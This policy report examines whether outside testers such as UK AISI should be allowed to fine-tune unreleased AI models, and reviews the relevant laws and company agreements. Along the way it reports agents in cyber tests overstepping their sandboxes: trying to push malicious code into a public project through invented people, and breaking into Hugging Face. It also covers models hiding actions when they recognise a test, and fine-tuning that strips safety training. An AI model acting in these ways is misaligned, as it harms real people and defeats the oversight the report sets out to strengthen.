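A developer that lets outsiders fine-tune an unreleased model, rather than only prompt it, risks leaking secrets and leaving the tester with a more dangerous model than the one it plans to release. The work also takes up engineers' time just before a launch, and some in the industry doubt that outsiders would find much the company doesn't already know. Several of these objections apply more strongly to handing over a model's weights than to allowing fine-tuning.

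### Theft and leaks

Developers want to protect their models' weights because anyone who copies them gets everything the developer paid to train. They also want to protect any hazardous findings a test produces, as well as their designs and training methods, which would help a competitor build a similar model.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for the think tank RUSI. They drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and had financial support from Google. They rated how much each type of access would help someone cause each type of harm, and judged permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, to be the riskiest.

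| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of how it was made | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
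| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | Not rated | High |

These ratings probably overstate the risk of fine-tuning through an interface, because the category also covers testers who can rewrite the weights directly. Hurel and colleagues worry about tampering partly because the change lasts and affects every later user. But a tester would affect later users only by altering the model the company sells, and the company can prevent this by providing a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. Fine-tuning also adds little to the risk of distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the original using its answers, because anyone who can query the model can already do this.

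Developers can still point to past leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. More recently, a few people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos using a breach at an outside vendor and their knowledge of how Anthropic formats its web addresses. According to SC Media, they then tried other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said the breach had not reached its systems.

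Meta could have prevented its leak by keeping the weights to itself, but that would not have stopped the intruders in the Mythos case, who needed only a way to use the model. If they had found a copy that a tester had trained to carry out attacks, they could have used that too. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, and checking the tester's security before access begins.

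They also want developers and testers to log and review sessions, which conflicts with UK AISI's request that developers not log its queries. A company needs some record to notice a stolen login, but recording only the time and volume of queries would help it do so without revealing the test.

Hurel and colleagues considered evaluation companies and independent researchers, so their ratings may not apply to a government institute. UK AISI can get help from the National Cyber Security Centre, but it can still leak information. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on its research platform had identified the institute by name. The agent also inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

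### A dangerous model in the tester's hands

A fine-tuned model can do harm even if nobody steals it. A tester who removes its refusals and trains it on attacks creates what the safeguards are meant to prevent, then gives it tools and a difficult goal. UK AISI had a serious incident in July 2026 without doing nearly this much.

To compare two simulated networks, the AI Security Institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. It reports that agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

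The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice until the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute stopped every run within an hour. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

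The institute did not report any fine-tuning of these models. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, did not need such instructions. A developer could reasonably argue that a tester who partly undoes this training by fine-tuning takes a greater risk, since the models behaved so badly even with it, although the incident doesn't show how much greater the risk would be.

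The institute said the agents acted this way because they were pursuing the goal it had set them. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. The institute admitted that, as models improved, it had been too slow to reconsider giving them internet access. It couldn't tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. In October AISI published a further investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour, which it described as an alignment failure.

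Eastern Eye reports that the AI Security Institute suspended testing of Mythos and notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. By 1 October the institute had made the security changes it had promised. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in these cyber tests.

Keeping such models away from outsiders would not remove the danger, because developers run similar tests themselves. OpenAI agents escaped from one of the company's own evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. But outside testers have made mistakes too. Anthropic traced four incidents to cyber evaluations built by a single partner. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

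OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in a test with Irregular, the security company. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same issue in one test scenario. The disclosures therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence that outside testers are careless.

Neither company responded by rejecting outside testing. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is important to work with outside evaluators to improve standards for test environments. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then let them resume under new conditions. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, testers must use hardened sandboxes without internet access,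 monitor runs continuously and confirm whether each task is possible. They must also first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision.

A tester could run a fine-tuned model under the same conditions. The model might score lower without internet access, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without it.

### Engineers and launch dates

Fine-tuning needs more help from a developer's staff than querying does. They have to keep each tester's version separate and investigate failed training runs, and the company's training software may not yet work with a new model. Anthropic had already found that working with METR took significant engineering support. Waiting a month for results also keeps a finished product off the market, while competitors may release theirs without waiting.

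Developers that sell fine-tuning have already built much of what testers need, and some methods require little extra storage. In low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a grid of weights in one layer of the network. If it has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. B could have 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 10,000 columns, so only 320,000 numbers need training, about 0.3% as many. The developer can delete the addition after the test and still have the original model. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which this method undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older public model. Teaching a model a difficult new skill may take more extensive training.

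Staffing also depends on what a company considers urgent. ITPro reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security after its incidents. Supporting a few outside testers would presumably take far fewer engineers.

The launch date is a better reason for refusing, because a short testing window limits fine-tuning more than other tests. However, testers don't need every result before the launch. If the public will only be able to query the model, testers can answer the most urgent questions about misuse with a helpful-only version. They could continue fine-tuning after the release and finish before the company offers fine-tuning to customers. The risk from stolen weights would go unmeasured for a while, but at present outsiders may not measure it at all.

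### Whether developers do it better

A developer knows how it trained the model, which settings work and where earlier versions failed. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, the company could imitate an expert attacker with a large budget. An outside team with three weeks and unfamiliar software might train the model badly and get a low score. If that team belonged to a government, people might take the score as official reassurance that the model is safe, which could be worse than having no outside test.

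This is a good reason to keep the developer's tests, but not a reason to rule out adding an outsider's. Suppose the developer's fine-tuned version of the model solves 40% of a set of exercises and the institute's version solves 25%. The model can still solve at least 40%, so the institute's lower result doesn't change the estimate. If the institute's version solves 55% instead, the developer learns that its own test underestimated the model. This holds as long as neither team trained its version on the test exercises and chance doesn't explain the difference.

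Outsiders may also think of different things to test, and the AI Security Institute points to state evaluators' expertise in national security. Some of the developer's advantage comes from its greater access, since outsiders would do better with the same tools and information.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The paper's proposed minimum also includes fine-tuning, the model's full reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations.

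A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding something from the user, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send questions and read answers can't run this experiment.

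Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in 6.5% of cases with Mythos Preview, which mentioned the test in 0.8%. Apollo therefore also wants outsiders to be able to steer a model's activations so that the model mistakes the test for real use, as Anthropic has done in its own tests.

Apollo evaluates models for the leading companies and would benefit from deeper access. Its evidence is mostly about how models tend to behave, so it bears less directly on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Activations matter for that question mainly if the model may be sandbagging. Parity alone wouldn't guarantee fine-tuning access, because a company that never fine-tunes its own models for dangerous-capability tests wouldn't have to let outside testers do so. Apollo's separate minimum for access covers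 that case.

### What can stand in for direct access

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, lists secure methods of fine-tuning among the tools the institute might develop. There are several ways to get some of the benefits of fine-tuning without giving testers the new model's weights.

| Arrangement | Who trains the model | Can the tester choose the data? | Can she keep it secret? | Is it the new model? |
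|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Tester, on the developer's computers | Yes, if nothing screens it out | Not reliably | Yes |
| Developer trains to a specification | Developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| On-site work | Either | If the developer agrees | Not reliably | Yes |
| Secure enclave | A program both sides approve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier or similar model | Usually the tester | Yes | Yes, if she has the weights | No |
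| Review of the developer's tests | Developer | No | She supplies none | Yes |

Of the alternatives, a fine-tuning interface limits testers the least for most questions about misuse. They can try again when a run fails, but they usually can't change the training objective or look inside the model. Their data and scored tasks also pass through the developer's computers, so a government may be unable to use classified information about threats, which is one of the main things it could add.

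The developer can also do the training to the tester's specification. The tester sends the data and states how long to train, how to choose the final version and what records she wants. This keeps the weights secure, but if the model doesn't improve, she still has to work out whether it lacks the ability or was trained badly. She could include a harmless task that she knows a similar model can learn from a few examples. If the new model learns that task but doesn't improve at cyberattacks, poor training is a less likely explanation. This check would catch mistakes more reliably than it would catch cheating, because a dishonest developer could train properly on the harmless task alone.

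Testers could also work on the developer's systems at its offices. They could then use internal tools and sensitive information without taking copies away, and get help from the people who built the model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which let in two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor after the Hugging Face attack. They were investigating an incident, not testing a capability, but their visit illustrates the drawbacks of working on site.

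OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company allowed the researchers in for only a few days. METR analysed the records partly with AI models similar to those involved, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The 91-page report was still the most comprehensive account of the attack at the time. Embedded evaluators might stay longer and have more time to train the models, but the company would still control the building and the computers.

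A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the people running the machine can't read it. This protects both the developer's weights and the tester's data. The two sides first agree on a program that will train and test the model. The processor loads the program, computes a fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The developer's system checks the signature and fingerprint before releasing the key that unlocks the weights, and the tester's system makes the same check before unlocking her data. The program then runs and releases only the results both sides have approved.

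In principle, this allows training on secret data and with custom objectives, but fine-tuning takes a lot of trial and error, and each change to the program would need approval. If the tester received only scores, they couldn't check the transcripts for refusals or broken tools, but transcripts of a successful attack could be dangerous to release. A large model also runs on many processors, all of which would need protection. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights, but warn that the computers that run models could be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. They also call for evidence on how well security controls work in practice.

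Another option is to fine-tune an earlier or similar model and use the result to estimate what the same training would do to the new one. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises an older helpful-only model's score from 30% to 45%, and the new helpful-only model scores 50% without it. Adding the same 15 points gives an estimate of 65%. The actual score could be lower if the developer has already taught the new model what the training adds, or higher if a more capable model learns more from the same examples.

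If the similar model has public weights, the tester can fine-tune it without permission. In 2026 AISI found that two leading public models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Public models are therefore imperfect substitutes for a new model, but a team can practice on one to prepare its training data and settings. This would save much of the time otherwise lost when the new model arrives.

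The easiest alternative for developers is to fine-tune and test the model themselves, then let outsiders review the work. Hurel and colleagues list confirming that developers' evaluations are sound as one of the recognised functions of outside assessors. Reviewers would need the training data, settings, transcripts and scores from several points during training, and should be able to ask for another run. In OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss, for example, the fine-tuned model rarely browsed the web, so a reviewer might have asked OpenAI to train it to browse more and test it again.

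Reviewers depend on the company to choose the right threats and keep complete records. The SC Media commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", like the records engineers keep when they change a live system, showing which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. If someone finds a fault months later, reviewers can use the receipt to check whether it affected the result they approved.

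## What laws, codes and agreements require

The European Commission can legally require a developer to provide access to a model for testing. UK AISI and CAISI can't, so they rely on what companies agree to give them. None of these arrangements clearly entitles an outside tester to fine-tune a model.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a way to show that they meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

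A company that signs this chapter must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a new model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. If the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without independent evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

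A company can also skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must do no better than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must not introduce materially different dangers. If the earlier model was on the market before the Code came out, it need not have gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think it unsafe. This spares companies from repeating a full test for every small update, but some new models could skip outside testing based on a comparison with an older model that no outsider checked.

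The Code entitles evaluators to "adequate access". As appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, token scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Evaluators should also get relevant information, including the system prompt, training data and past results, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. Because access is given "as appropriate", the company decides first what a particular test needs. The Code doesn't sort these kinds of access into ranked levels like AL1 to AL3, described earlier.

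The access list doesn't include fine-tuning. A separate passage on elicitation gives it as one example of how evaluators can avoid underestimating a model, and requires them to be at least as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Outside evaluators must follow the same rules, so they have a good argument for fine-tuning access when customers will be able to fine-tune the model. A company that keeps its model closed could reply that likely attackers won't be able to fine-tune it, and that better tools and more computation are enough. The company would then need to explain why it had left out theft of the weights.

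The Code requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods. UK AISI had about five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that held a public call for evaluators for 20 business days and then gave them another 20 to test would need about eight weeks, so it would have to start looking for evaluators well before the model was finished.

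Two other rules in the Code address concerns that UK AISI has raised. A company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. It must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what access it gave its own evaluators and outside ones. It can have the outside evaluators report their access directly instead. The AI Office can therefore notice if a company fine-tuned the model itself but only let outsiders query it.

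Companies must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change an unreleased model's weights, and should limit how many people have such access. A developer could cite these security duties as a reason for giving testers an interface instead of the weights, but the duties don't stop the developer from offering fine-tuning through that interface.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The required access again does not include fine-tuning, and the exemption for similarly safe models also applies. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

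### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary, as the experts who led its drafting say in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, and as the law firm Latham & Watkins says in its overview, *EU AI Act* (2025). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a partial copy of the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act but can show its compliance in another way. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

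The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a company is complying when its documents don't settle the question. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

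This wording doesn't mention fine-tuning or a helpful-only version. "Appropriate technical means" might cover both, but a company could dispute that. The power also suits an investigation better than a routine test in the weeks before a launch. The Decoder reported that a first draft of the Code named the AI Office as one possible tester before deployment. The final version of the section on outside evaluation requires only qualified independent evaluators, so a company can meet it without giving the model to any government.

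### What companies have promised governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, their home governments or bodies those governments approve. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so for OpenAI and Anthropic it is the US government, not Britain's. The commitments don't specify which version of a model evaluators should get, how long they should have it or whether they should be able to fine-tune it.

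UK AISI's agreements are more specific about who will work together, but they don't guarantee access to the next model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary. OpenAI therefore chose to supply the helpful-only versions that UK AISI received that year, and it could supply less next time. The interruption of autumn 2026 showed that the White House might also influence what British testers receive.

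CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary as well. CAISI said that developers had given it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, but this doesn't show that they are required to. Published accounts of the agreements don't mention fine-tuning. In practice, CAISI may be in a stronger position than UK AISI because the leading American companies have more reason to keep their own government satisfied.

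California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't give evaluators a right to access models. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would go further by requiring developers to let independent evaluators routinely review their models. The bill would also let the government block a release if it found an imminent risk of a catastrophe killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The article doesn't specify which version of a model evaluators would get. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

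### OpenAI's agreements with private assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

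Each assessor has a different task and different terms.

| Assessor | What it will study | Described access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Code, datasets, training records with reasoning and rewards, queries to checkpoints | Four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | Not stated |
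| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internals | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not stated |

None of the published descriptions mentions fine-tuning. In a post that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says that METR may run "elicitation experiments", a term that can include fine-tuning. But the only model access the post describes for METR is sampling from checkpoints. OpenAI also promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computation they need for independent testing, which doesn't settle whether they can fine-tune the models. The agreements may allow some fine-tuning, but the published descriptions don't establish that they do.

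The omission matters less here than it would in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the assessors are mostly studying how models tend to behave during training and inside the company, and fine-tuning a model could change those tendencies. A series of checkpoints and the rewards the model received are more useful for this. They could show, for example, whether an unwanted behavior appeared after a particular stage of training, but not how much a month of training on cyberattacks would add to the model's skill.

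OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company with "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. It can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI chooses them. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose its intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad for the company.

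Apollo can state publicly what it couldn't examine and how any redactions affected its conclusions. This right is valuable because UK AISI's reports often leave such details out. But Apollo can't publish something it learnt only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

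Critics compared these terms with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the research teams' members and choose whom they talk to. thezvi points out that the assessors don't get the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman's promise should already have covered.

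OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says it designed the rules with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard terms for such work yet. Both points are reasonable, and a company that has just had serious security failures has good reason to limit who can see its systems. But the limits may affect the results. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

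Private assessors now get source code and training data that UK AISI isn't known to have received, while the government institutes have had helpful-only models and prototype safeguards for studying misuse. An institute with both kinds of access would be much better able to explain a low score.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Version or material | Fine-tuning | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Helpful-only version and internals, as appropriate | Named as a method of elicitation, not as a form of access | Voluntary to sign |
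| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | API, other technical means, source code | Not mentioned | Law, with fines |
| Seoul commitments | No one in particular | Not specified | Not mentioned | Voluntary |
| UK AISI's agreements | UK AISI | What the company supplies | Often unavailable, by the institute's account | Voluntary |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI | Versions with reduced safeguards | Not mentioned in published accounts | Voluntary |
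| OpenAI's agreements | Four private assessors | Checkpoints, code and data, within an agreed scope | Not mentioned in published accounts | Agreed with each assessor |

### Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

The British government has not ruled out a legal duty to submit models for testing. eWeek reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, before the interruption in the autumn, but accepted that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

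In October Narayan went further and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute responded that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was due to warn a parliamentary committee on 30 November of the "huge risks" of frontier models. He had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, but the article mentions no plan for compulsory testing.

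MPs have made the most detailed case for requiring access by law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. It argues that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

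Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that its fix for a GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked, because UK AISI, which had found the jailbreak, couldn't properly test the fix. A duty to supply the release version, with enough time to test it, would have let the institute check the fix, but would not necessarily have helped it measure the model's capabilities.

The first argument against compulsory testing is that Britain has little power over the companies concerned. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but companies might then release their models there late or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) makes this case, citing research by the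 Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of compulsory testing. Britain had no such requirement, so something else must have caused its delays, and the four-point difference between the UK and the EU could reflect many other rules. Smith's underlying concern is still serious. British companies need the newest models to find and fix flaws in their software, and a country without a leading developer has no substitute if American companies withhold their models.

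A condition on sales would also miss some of the models that matter most. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, so a duty that applied only to models on the British market would not have covered it. Attackers abroad could still use such a model against British targets. And if the White House had asked for a delay while British law demanded early access, the companies would probably have put the American request first.

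Forcing companies to give access by law could also damage existing cooperation. It would be hard to write a law that required everything OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025, such as weekly meetings. A company facing a regulator might also have its lawyers decide what to send. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

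The committee proposes separating the two roles. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, distinct from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of a company's claims and delay or prohibit a release, while the institute would supply the technical evidence. This might preserve some trust, but developers would know that whatever they showed the institute could reach the regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute respond to the loss of goodwill by depending less on early access. It could help build up Britain's private testing industry and do more research that doesn't need developers' permission.

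Parliament is already considering one law that touches on AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government proposed a new clause in October, and people disagree about how far it reaches. Smith reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Others describe a much narrower power. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the clause as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. On the narrower reading, the clause would help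 investigators after an incident but would not give UK AISI a model before its release.

If the government legislates, it will have to define what companies must submit. eWeek points out that a duty could cover the model alone or an agent with tools, logins and permission to run programs. The law would also need to specify which version testers get and what they may do with it. Otherwise, a company could meet a duty to provide "access" by offering a safety-tuned model behind its filters. The EU's list would be a useful starting point, but lawmakers who wanted testers to fine-tune would have to add that explicitly, along with enough time to do it.
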